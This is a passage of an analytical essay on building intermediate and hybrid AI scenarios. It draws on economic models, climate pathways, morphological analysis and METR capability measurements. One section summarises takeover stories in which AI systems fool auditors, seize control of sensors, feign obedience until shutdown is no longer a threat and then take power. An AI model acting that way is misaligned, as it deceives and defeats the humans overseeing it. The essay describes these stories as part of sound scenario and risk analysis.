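| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% | outside the range |

On every outcome where the substantial case falls between the modest and extreme cases, it is much closer to the modest one, partly because the formula multiplies m, d and a. If all three were halfway between their modest and extreme values, the productivity gain would be about 4.6 percent, whereas the midpoint between the modest and extreme gains is about 7.6 percent. The values Korinek and colleagues chose give gains of roughly 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent, so the middle gain is almost exactly the geometric mean of the other two.

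Unemployment is even closer to the modest case because the model has something like a threshold. In normal times, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month. A firm that needs to shrink by less than that can leave the vacated jobs unfilled, and it lays people off only if it needs to shrink by more. Unemployment still rises a little in the substantial case because people who quit struggle to find new work. In the extreme case, jobs disappear much faster than people quit, so firms lay workers off.

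Total labour income is highest in the middle case, where workers receive a slightly smaller share of a noticeably larger economy. In the extreme case the economy is a third larger but labour's share is a quarter smaller, so total labour income barely changes. Because labour income is higher in the middle case than at either end, it can't be a weighted average of the two, and a middle scenario that includes it could in principle change which policy has the smallest worst-case regret.

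It would be unwise to rely on this peak, however, because it depends on how easily the economy can add capital. The peak appears under the assumption that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital brings in 3 percent more of it. If the response is only 1 percent, labour income, calculated as output times labour's share, falls by about 17 percent in the extreme case and 2 percent in the substantial one. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, labour income rises by about 17 percent in the extreme case and 4 or 5 percent in the substantial one. Labour does best in the middle only when the response is within a narrow range.

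The unemployment figures also depend on an uncertain assumption about how quickly cognitive wages fall. In the extreme case, if wages adjust at once, unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6 percent, but their wages are 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, unemployment is 24 percent. The substantial case is less sensitive, with unemployment of 4.5 to 5.4 percent for the stickier wages tested.

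A scenario with a middle figure for output can still be bad for workers. Korinek and colleagues ran a version that combined the substantial values for capability, adoption and productivity with scarce capital and the extreme values for replacement, new tasks and job search. Output was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, not far from the substantial case. But labour income was lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of output, and keeping cognitive workers' income at its old level would have taken 84 percent of the economy's gain. A government that knew only the output figure would have badly underestimated the need for redistribution.

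### Who built the model and what it leaves out

All five authors are listed under Anthropic, which sells AI, and some of their starting values come from records of how people use Claude. The paper includes the usual statement that its views are the authors' own. Many outside economists commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect is close to the modest case. On the paper's companion web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic says it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. It also lists criticisms it has not resolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme case was more of a thought experiment than a scenario, and others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data.

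For anyone building an intermediate scenario, the most important omission in Korinek and colleagues' model is the feedback loop in AI research, where faster research produces better AI. They set the gain from each use by hand and call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. Anthropic says the extreme case would probably require AI that improves itself, which the model does not include. The model's extreme growth rate, about 15 percent, is close to the arithmetic mean of the 2 and 30 percent at the start of this section, so one group's extreme case could serve as another's intermediate scenario.

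The model has no advanced robots, which helps explain why wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme case. Displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the full wage there, so their losses in the model are probably too small. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, and the cycle in which layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs. Government policy does not respond to events. The projections end in 2030, largely because the model does not include progress in robotics.

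### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They converted the answers into inputs and ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question.

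The median result was close to the substantial case, with output 8.6 percent above the path without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent, but it came from a mixture of high and low inputs. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, a level of capability much closer to the extreme value than to the substantial one. The answers on adoption and time saved were close to the substantial values, but respondents thought AI would replace the worker only about as often as in the modest case.

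The model calculated growth and unemployment from respondents' answers to other questions. Respondents were not asked about either, although NPR reported that the average respondent "projects" a boost to growth and disruption for workers. The model's remaining inputs were set to the substantial case's values, which makes its results somewhat more likely to agree with that case.

About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on a suitable task, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time. Answers also depended on the wording of the question. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but their median answer about their own working hours was 27 percent. That lower figure would put m at about 0.17, below even the modest case.

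### When the middle becomes the default

Headlines about the Anthropic paper did not favour the middle case. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) opened with the extreme case and said more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed, although the model's figure is 17.9 percent. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) noted the company would not say which was more likely.

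"Middle of the Road", or SSP2, is one of five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which climate researchers use as common accounts of how societies might develop this century. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) explains that the designers started with the outcomes they wanted, which were worlds where it would be easy or hard to cut emissions and easy or hard to adapt to a warmer climate. They then asked experts which features of society would produce each combination, wrote the narratives, and revised them until they fitted. In SSP2, both tasks are moderately hard. The designers meant the pathways mainly for researchers, not as direct advice to policymakers.

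*The marker quantification of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathway 2* (Fricko, Havlik and colleagues, 2016) turned "moderately" into numbers, mostly by continuing historical patterns. The energy needed per dollar of output fell by about 1.2 percent a year between 1971 and 2010. In SSP2 it keeps falling by 1.3 percent a year, compared with 0.2 percent in SSP3, a world of rival regions, and 1.7 percent in SSP1, a sustainable one. Average world income per person in 2100 is about $60,000 in SSP2, compared with $22,000 in SSP3 and $82,000 in SSP1. SSP2 is therefore nearly three quarters of the way from SSP3 to SSP1 on energy and about two thirds of the way on income, whereas Anthropic's substantial case is only about a fifth of the way from modest to extreme on output.

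SSP2 takes a middle position on the inputs, but without climate policy it still leads to nearly 4°C of warming by the end of the century.

Fricko and colleagues state that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, but other researchers have often needed a single set of population and income figures, and SSP2 is the natural choice. *A dataset of human capital-weighted population estimates for 185 countries* says SSP2 "can be considered as the reference scenario" because it follows historical patterns. *Assessing future heat stress across China* describes it as "business-as-usual". *MUSE-RASA captures human dimension in climate-energy-economic models via global geoAI-ML agent datasets* simply takes its output and population figures from SSP2. These three papers show how SSP2 can become a default, though not how common this is. SSP2's creators are partly responsible, because they tied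 it to past trends and placed it in a tradition of "dynamics-as-usual" scenarios.

Following past trends is a defensible way to choose a middle value in climate work, where the extremes lie on either side of the trend. It works poorly for AI, because extending different trends can lead to opposite extremes. Continuing the American economy's historical two percent growth gives the gradual extreme. Extending the trend in AI capabilities points toward the fast extreme, as in AI 2027, which based the opening years of its story largely on that trend.

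## Combining features from several dimensions

Korinek and colleagues' model has seven inputs with three values each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible futures. The three that were named and publicized each take all seven values from the same column, and the rest are hybrids. Some hybrids make no sense, and many differ too little from a neighbour to matter to policymakers, but a few are probably as important as the three named futures. One likely candidate combines extreme capability with modest use.

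Morphological analysis is a way to find those few. The builder chooses the dimensions, sets the possible values on each, lists every combination, removes those that cannot or should not be kept, groups the rest, and writes a story for each group. A computer can list the combinations, but the other steps depend on judgement, and any of them can unintentionally eliminate hybrids.

Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018) illustrates the method with Norwegian defence planning. Four parameters describe any threat to Norway: who acts, with what goal, by what method and with what means. Each parameter has an exhaustive set of values, so planners can leave out a kind of threat only by deliberately ruling it out. Exhaustive coverage is harder to achieve for AI, where people disagree even about which dimensions to include.

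### Judging combinations in pairs

Reviewing hundreds of combinations is tedious, so most builders judge pairs of values instead. If two values are incompatible, builders can discard every combination that contains both. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), who study how to look for technology on other planets, give a worked example in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. They wanted self-consistent scenarios of Earth a thousand years from now.

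They described a future society by its economy (scarcity or abundance), its politics (rule by one, by few, by all or by none) and its structure (hierarchical or distributed), which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. They then scored each of the 20 possible pairs of values for consistency, from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Rule by one, for instance, does not fit a distributed society. Rejecting eight pairs that scored 0 or 1 left only three of the 16 societies and eliminated rule by none. One of the three resembles the present world, with rule by few, hierarchy and scarcity.

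Technology had five dimensions, with 360 combinations and 113 pairs. Haqq-Misra and colleagues said a shorter list would make the later work easier, and this time they kept only pairs with the top score. More than half of the pairs passed (63 of 113), but only 3 percent of the combinations did (11 of 360). After merging similar combinations and matching them with the three societies, they had ten scenarios.

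The two percentages differ so much because a combination of five values contains ten pairs, and all ten have to pass. The effect grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, so if a panel rejected one pair in twenty at random, only about 0.95³⁶ = 16 percent of the combinations would survive. A strict threshold probably excludes hybrids more often than other combinations, since they combine values that people are not used to seeing together, and a cautious rater will give such a pair a 2 where a familiar one gets a 3.

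### Nine questions with yes-or-no answers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis to build a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff identified 25 parameters (the published tables list 22) that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. They then kept nine that they considered roughly independent and turned each into a yes-or-no question.

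| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does common tasks of more than five steps in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
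| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
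| US–China race | Both governments have launched huge projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most advanced AI |

The staff dropped quick uptake of AI (more than a billion weekly users) and job loss (American unemployment at least five points higher) from the list because they saw both as consequences of other parameters, mainly of how capable AI is. This sensibly shortens the list, but it assumes that adoption follows capability, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Without diffusion on the list, the method cannot produce a hybrid scenario with fast capabilities and slow diffusion, so a writer would have to add it separately.

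Yes-or-no answers also can't represent intermediate values. If AI doubled the speed of research, the answer to the second question would be no, the same as if AI had contributed nothing. Any middle scenario built from such a list therefore has to be a hybrid.

### What four rules removed

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Staff at the Centre for Future Generations checked pairs and triplets of answers for ones that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and published four rules for removing combinations. The Centre's *The future of AI*, which presents the finished scenarios, separates fast futures from gradual ones by whether research is automated. It therefore helps to count separately how many combinations the rules remove from the 256 with automated research and the 256 without it.

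| Combination removed | Removed from the 256 with automated research | Removed from the 256 without |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | 0 | 128 |
| US–China race, no automated research | 0 | 128 |
| Powerful open-weight models, no guardrails | 64 | 64 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | 32 | 32 |
| All four rules together | 88 | 214 |
| **Combinations left** | **168** | **42** |

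The last two rules apply equally to combinations with and without automated research. One keeps three quarters of the combinations and the other seven eighths, which leaves 256 × 3/4 × 7/8 = 168 in each half. The first two rules apply only to combinations without automated research, and each removes half of those that remain, reducing 168 to 42. In total, 210 of the 512 combinations remain, and four out of five of them have automated research, although the original list had equal numbers of gradual and fast futures.

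The Centre gives a reason for each rule. It considers an arms race without automated research unrealistic because governments would not treat AI as a national security priority without the explosive gains that such research brings. This is debatable, since governments can race for gains they only expect, and AI that is merely good at hacking or guiding drones might be reason enough to race.

The alignment rule exists because unsolved alignment is less of a concern if AI never becomes very capable. That would justify treating "solved" and "unsolved" as one case in gradual futures. The rule instead deletes "unsolved", so in every remaining gradual future somebody has found a method for controlling systems beyond human judgement. It would be odd for people to make that discovery in the futures where it is least needed. Merging the two cases would also leave 42 combinations, but more believable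 ones.

Only the front-runner rule rests on something like a contradiction. An American company that leads everyone by a year cannot also lead China by less than a year. The Centre makes an exception for worlds with a multilateral agreement, where the front-runner might be an international consortium. But the explanation of the rule describes a "narrow" lead as at least a year, the opposite of the definition in the table of parameters. That wording removes the contradiction, and with it the reason for the rule.

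The open-weight rule has a worse problem, because it removes the futures it was meant to keep. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The staff write that they left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more useful for policymakers to think about. The printed rule instead removes the combination of open-weight models and guardrails that fail. The mistake doesn't change the number of futures left, since either version deletes one of four possible pairs of answers and leaves 210, but it does change which futures they are. Among the 42 gradual combinations, 14 have powerful open-weight models. In all 14, the guardrails hold under the printed rule but fail under the rule described in the prose. Strictly speaking, neither version captures the idea, because the parameter covers guardrails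 only in closed models and biological design tools.

In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the finished scenarios, AI progress is gradual and an American company releases the weights of a capable agent in late 2027. By December a group of researchers has broken its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking brings down retailers, logistics networks and town governments.

Mistakes like these are easy to make, but they can be caught by counting how many combinations remain on each side of every dimension after pruning and rechecking any rule that empties one side. It also helps to record whether each combination was removed because it was impossible, seemed unlikely, or was not interesting, since readers who see only the final scenarios will tend to assume that the missing ones were impossible.

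### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The staff reduced the 210 combinations to ten narratives by asking which kinds of world a policymaker must see, rather than by sorting the combinations mechanically. One was an arms race, which they defined in its typical form as automated research, a marginal American lead and no treaty. They then varied the remaining answers one by one, asking whether a change such as open-weight models or solved alignment would alter the decisions a government faces. If it would not, they folded that variation into another scenario.

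They then wrote each scenario year by year and showed drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, leaving out people who worked for AI companies. The first draft of the arms race scenario ended in open conflict, but some experts thought a long, wary standoff was more likely, so the final version has both endings. The Centre also rewrote an ending of its "Take-off" scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive models that anyone could download.

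Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present the result in *Advanced AI* as five scenarios with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They place the scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and say the positions are approximate. Judging by the stories, AI falls short of tripling the speed of research in both endings of Plateau and of Big AI. Four of the ten endings are therefore gradual, compared with one in five of the combinations that survived pruning, so the staff's judgment of what readers needed partly reversed the effect of the pruning.

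Big AI is a hybrid that combines a moderate pace of AI progress with an extreme concentration of power. AI agents speed up research by about half, and people still have to supervise them. In the ending called "Silicon blackmail", American growth rises by one percentage point and unemployment goes up a little, which would fit an unremarkable middle forecast. But five American firms control the agents that every office depends on. When the European Union enforces its rules, the firms pause their services there, and Europe has nothing to replace them with. The danger comes from the combination, so an intermediate scenario that varied only the pace would miss it.

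The Centre decided not to attach probabilities to the endings, but it did attach other numbers, such as the growth of computing power used in the largest training runs, which starts at 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times in Take-off. The staff chose these numbers to match the stories, so the match is not evidence that a story is coherent.

### Six axes in Whitehall

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds on scenarios that the office made in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Those scenarios were based on five uncertainties (capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics), and the office described two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

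Voting can fail to produce a diverse set of scenarios, because a voter who picks favourites one at a time can easily choose two that resemble each other. In the 2026 edition, which separates job losses from adoption, the office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six axes, so it is possible to check for such similarities.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
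|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

High distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that people can afford their systems. High displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers. The scores are relative. Even a capability score of 1 means that AI writes nearly all code by 2030, so the slowest British scenario still assumes substantial progress. The office defines only the ends of each axis, so the meaning of a 2 or a 4 depends on the scenario narratives.

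The AI systems in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have nearly identical abilities, matching an average person at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The fall in consumer spending almost cancels the economic benefit of AI, much of the profit leaves Britain, and tax revenue falls.

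A treasury that asked only how capable AI would be in 2030 would get the same answer in both scenarios but need opposite budgets. However, the scenarios differ on all five other axes, so comparing them can't show whether competition among AI companies, international standards or scarce chips makes the difference to British workers. Augmented Growth also combines most of the good features, as it is better than Transformation Economy on distribution, security, displacement and cooperation. A user who wanted to know the effect of market concentration would need a third scenario that changed only that axis.

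Adding up the differences in score gives a rough distance between two scenarios, if a step counts the same on every axis. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are 10 points apart. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are 8 apart, the smallest distance in the set, although their AI differs by two steps. The largest distance is 17, between Slow Burn and Take-Off.

Open Frontier is the most instructive hybrid of the five. AI progress slows, partly because a conflict in East Asia interrupts chip supplies, while cheap open-weight models spread quickly and criminals and states use them for constant cyberattacks. The Centre's rule against scenarios with an arms race but no automated research would exclude worlds very like this one. The rule does not allow for hostility between governments helping to slow AI progress, as it does in Open Frontier.

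### The missing combination

The three British scenarios that score 3 or more for capability all score 4 or 5 for adoption. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will lead to more adoption, and that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers hold.

This gap has already affected the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed high capability and selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its officials reinterpreted the adoption axis for hospitals and care homes, so they may well have discussed slow uptake. But all three scenarios are scored as having at least widespread use of AI, even though hospitals are among the most likely places for slow adoption.

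A variant of Take-Off can fill the gap with little work. It keeps capability at 5 and distribution at 2, since the leading systems belong to a few developers, and sets adoption and displacement at 1, security at 2 and cooperation at 2. The combination of capability 5 and adoption 1 needs defending, because firms would have every reason to buy such systems and some would find a way. But in Take-Off the best systems appear only from 2029, the public gets versions that lag by about six months, and the horizon is 2030. An adoption score of 4 in that scenario therefore requires firms to reorganise around the new systems in a year or so, although they would have had earlier AI to practise on. American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Low adoption is arguably the easier assumption to defend over so short a period.

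The new hybrid scenario is 8 points from Slow Burn and 9 from Take-Off, the slowest and fastest British futures. An intermediate scenario with the midpoint on every axis is 8.5 points from each, so the two are about equally moderate by this measure, though they differ greatly. In the intermediate scenario, AI is fairly capable and fairly common, and its effects would be visible in statistics on jobs and productivity. In the hybrid, those statistics would look like Slow Burn's, while a handful of organisations had systems better than any human expert.

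### Gradual futures that end badly

Accounts of gradual disempowerment suggest that slow progress can be dangerous, so a scenario with a moderate pace is not necessarily moderately dangerous. Of seven well-known stories in which AI systems take power from people, five involve no sudden jump in capability. The stories fit in a small table because they differ mainly along three dimensions: whether there is such a jump, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have.

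| | The systems pursue the goal from their training, and it was a bad goal | The systems picked up some other goal during training |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump, one system | The classic superintelligence story | A second version of the same story |
| Sudden jump, many systems | Flash Economy | None |
| No sudden jump, one system wins | Soft takeoff | Soft takeoff |
| No sudden jump, many systems | What failure looks like, part 1; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web | What failure looks like, part 2 |

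Sorting existing stories along three dimensions leaves one of the eight cells empty. That cell would hold a story in which several systems become superintelligent within months, each with goals its developers never intended. Such a story does not seem absurd, particularly if companies copy one another's training methods. Finding gaps like this is one of the better uses of morphological analysis.

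In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes companies and governments handing more and more work to AI systems trained on goals they can measure. A police system, for example, learns to reduce reported crime, which is not the same as preventing crime. There is no moment of takeover, and people may survive, but measured success diverges from real success until people have little say in what happens. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the systems try to make the world look good to their overseers. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a wonderful quarter, and when people notice, they install better sensors. Such repairs work for years and reassure everyone, but eventually the systems find it easier to control the sensors than to improve the world.

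In *Production Web*, by Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, the systems have the cruder goal of maximising output, and they eventually use up the water and air that people need. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* is the most violent of these stories. The systems acquire goals of their own, obey as long as disobedience would get them shut down, and then take control during a war or some other crisis. Across the stories, the further the goal is from what people want, the sooner the situation becomes irreversible.

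A scenario can avoid a sudden jump without being at the gradual extreme. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff* assumes progress much faster than today's, after which one system buys enough computing power to leave the others behind. Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, by contrast, could unfold at almost any pace. Leading researchers on AI safety and governance took scenarios without a sudden jump seriously in a 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. Asked to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent, and to divide the probability among causes, they gave on average 34 percent to the two parts of *What failure looks like* and 16 percent to sudden superintelligence. The respondents work on such dangers, and the figures do not show how likely a catastrophe is, because they assume one has happened.

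Slower progress gives people time to notice and correct problems, which is the best reason to expect gradual futures to be safer. A long series of small repairs may be enough if each one removes a real fault, but repairs that only teach systems to hide faults postpone the failure until the systems are stronger. Small accidents can frighten governments into acting, but they can also damage the institutions that would have to act.

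Neither of the two scenario sets handles this fully. The Centre's alignment rule excludes every gradual future in which nobody has solved alignment, and every story in the bottom row of the table requires such a future. The British set does better in Transformation Economy, which scores 4 out of 5 on security. Its AI systems generally do what their operators want. People still approve the major decisions but overrule AI less and less often, and the office expects them to become increasingly disempowered in the 2030s even if the systems remain secure. This is close to gradual disempowerment. Representing it requires an axis for how much people still decide, separate from whether AI obeys.

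### Letting machines list and argue

The six British axes have five levels each, so they allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A computer can list these instantly, but somebody has to judge the pairs of values. There are 15 × 25 = 375 pairs, which would take a workshop about 31 hours at five minutes each. Time pressure is one reason that builders use two values per dimension, which leaves out intermediate values.

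Language models can shorten this step. Haqq-Misra and colleagues had Claude describe each pair of values in words and argue briefly for and against its consistency. They found that this saved a lot of time, especially for the 113 pairs on technology, but some of Claude's assessments were wrong, so they reviewed every pair and made the decisions themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, but they may still be biased in a subtler way. The public debate about AI contains many versions of the two poles and few hybrids, so a model trained on it may well rate the familiar combinations as more consistent. One precaution is to ask the model, for every pair it rejects, what would have to happen for both values to hold, and to have a person read the answers.

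*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the human panel with simulated experts. It uses them for cross-impact balance, a method that scores how each feature influences the others, and then simulates many paths from 2025 to 2050. Simulated experts are inexpensive and don't drop out partway. But if they all run on the same model, they may agree with each other far more than real experts would, which would remove much of the reason for using a panel.

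In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) argue that language models write scenarios that read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that morphological analysis produces only an end state, without the events that lead there. Their program contains no language model. An analyst writes down which events can happen, what each requires and what each actor wants, and a solver finds every outcome that a short chain of events can reach. The program does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures.

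They tried it on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. The solver could reach eight combinations that contained a war within five events. Those eight involved five pairs of countries, three of which fought within the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. No pair outside those five went to war. The match is less impressive because the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had begun, and they present it as an illustration, not a test.

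The program's failures are at least as useful to a scenario builder. A second trial, on shipping through the Suez Canal, missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, when attacks in the Red Sea delayed parts for Tesla, Volvo and others. The program allowed at most five events, and a stoppage needed more. Such a limit favours futures close to the present. The program did find the outcome in which ships divert around Africa, but it attributed the diversion to a blocked canal instead of the attacks. A government preparing for a blockage might have bought tugboats, which would not have protected ships from attack.

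Nobody seems to have applied this kind of solver to AI, and someone would first have to list the possible events. The requirement is useful for any hybrid, even without a solver. To defend a scenario with high capability and low adoption, a builder should be able to name the events that lead there from today, such as a developer withholding its best model or a court holding a hospital liable for an AI's diagnosis, and put them in a workable order.

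## Letting the pace differ by sector, country and period

A hybrid scenario with very capable AI and little adoption still has a single pace for the whole economy. A more detailed hybrid applies one extreme to some sectors or countries and the opposite extreme to others, or changes the pace partway through. The builder then has to explain why the pace differs, and the most general explanation is that fast steps have to wait for slow ones.

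### Slow steps limit the whole

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 30 of those hours ten times faster. The 30 hours shrink to 3 and the other 70 remain, so the project takes 73 hours and runs 100/73 = 1.37 times faster. If AI instead makes 90 of the hours 100 times faster, they shrink to 0.9 hours. The project then takes 10.9 hours and runs 9.2 times faster. Writing s for the share of the work that AI speeds up and k for how many times faster that share becomes,

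speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Even infinitely fast AI would speed up the two projects by factors of at most 1.43 and 10. In the 30 percent case, extending AI to another 10 percent of the work gives a speed-up of 1.56, more than any increase in k alone could achieve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, calls the slow steps "weak links". It points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

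The formula assumes that the project needs every step in a fixed amount, that the untouched steps take as long as before, and that AI adds no work of its own. It also assumes that the hours spent on each step add up. If the steps run side by side, the project's duration depends on the longest one. An architect who finishes the drawings in a day instead of five months does not finish the project any sooner if a six-month planning application was running at the same time.

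People can also get around a slow step by using more of whatever has become cheap. A patient might accept an AI consultation at home in place of a hospital appointment, for example. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers shift towards a step when its relative cost falls by 1 percent. The gain in the value of output is then

gain = ((1 − s) + s·k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

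which becomes k^s when σ is 1 and the earlier formula when σ is 0.

| How easily cheap steps replace slow ones | 30% of the work, 10 times faster | 90% of the work, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.6 | 28 |
| Fairly easily (σ = 1) | 2.0 | 63 |
| Very easily (σ = 2) | 3.7 | 90 |

The AI is identical in every row of the right-hand column, but the gain varies tenfold, so two people can agree completely about the technology and still expect very different economies. The economists Jones and Tonetti are relatively pessimistic about substitution. In their work on automation, slowly improving human labour limits output even when machines do most tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) treat production bottlenecks as one of nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up growth about tenfold in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*.

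New tasks can raise or lower the benefit from AI. If somebody has to spend 10 hours checking the AI's work on each project, the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 4.8 in the 90 percent case and from 1.37 to 1.2 in the 30 percent case. The economy gets the full benefit of the 9.2 speed-up only if there is demand for nine times as many projects. Otherwise, the benefit depends on what people do with the hours they save, and new kinds of work then add to it.

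### How uneven the pace was in 2026

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long they take skilled people. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

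Progress is slower where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The pace differs even inside a single AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involve launching one, and 25 percent of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. So OpenAI's agents do about as well on jobs of a few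 hours as public models do on METR's 27-hour tasks. The tasks and models differ, but measurement alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its own tasks as "cleaner" than real paid work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing and that forecasts based on benchmarks mislead people about how soon AI will do long projects alone. He may be right about the level, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is not slow progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes. People must find and correct these, which is the extra checking step in the calculation above.

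METR's study of Anthropic, which used the company's internal data from August to October 2026, gives an idea of how much slow steps can limit overall progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. In informal polls, employees said the newest model let them work up to twelve times faster. The two figures would be consistent if the twelvefold gain applied to about 55 percent of the work and the rest went at its old speed. That is only an illustration, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful.

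Adoption moves at a different speed again. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the results by firm size. In the six surveys up to early October 2026, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with between 21 and 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees. The share of large firms rose by roughly a third from about 30 percent at the start of the year, while the time horizon, at METR's rate, grew about fivefold. The comparison gives only some sense of the gap, because the units differ and a share cannot keep doubling. Two changes to the survey question matter for extending the series. In November 2025 the Bureau widened it from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, and in October 2026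 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

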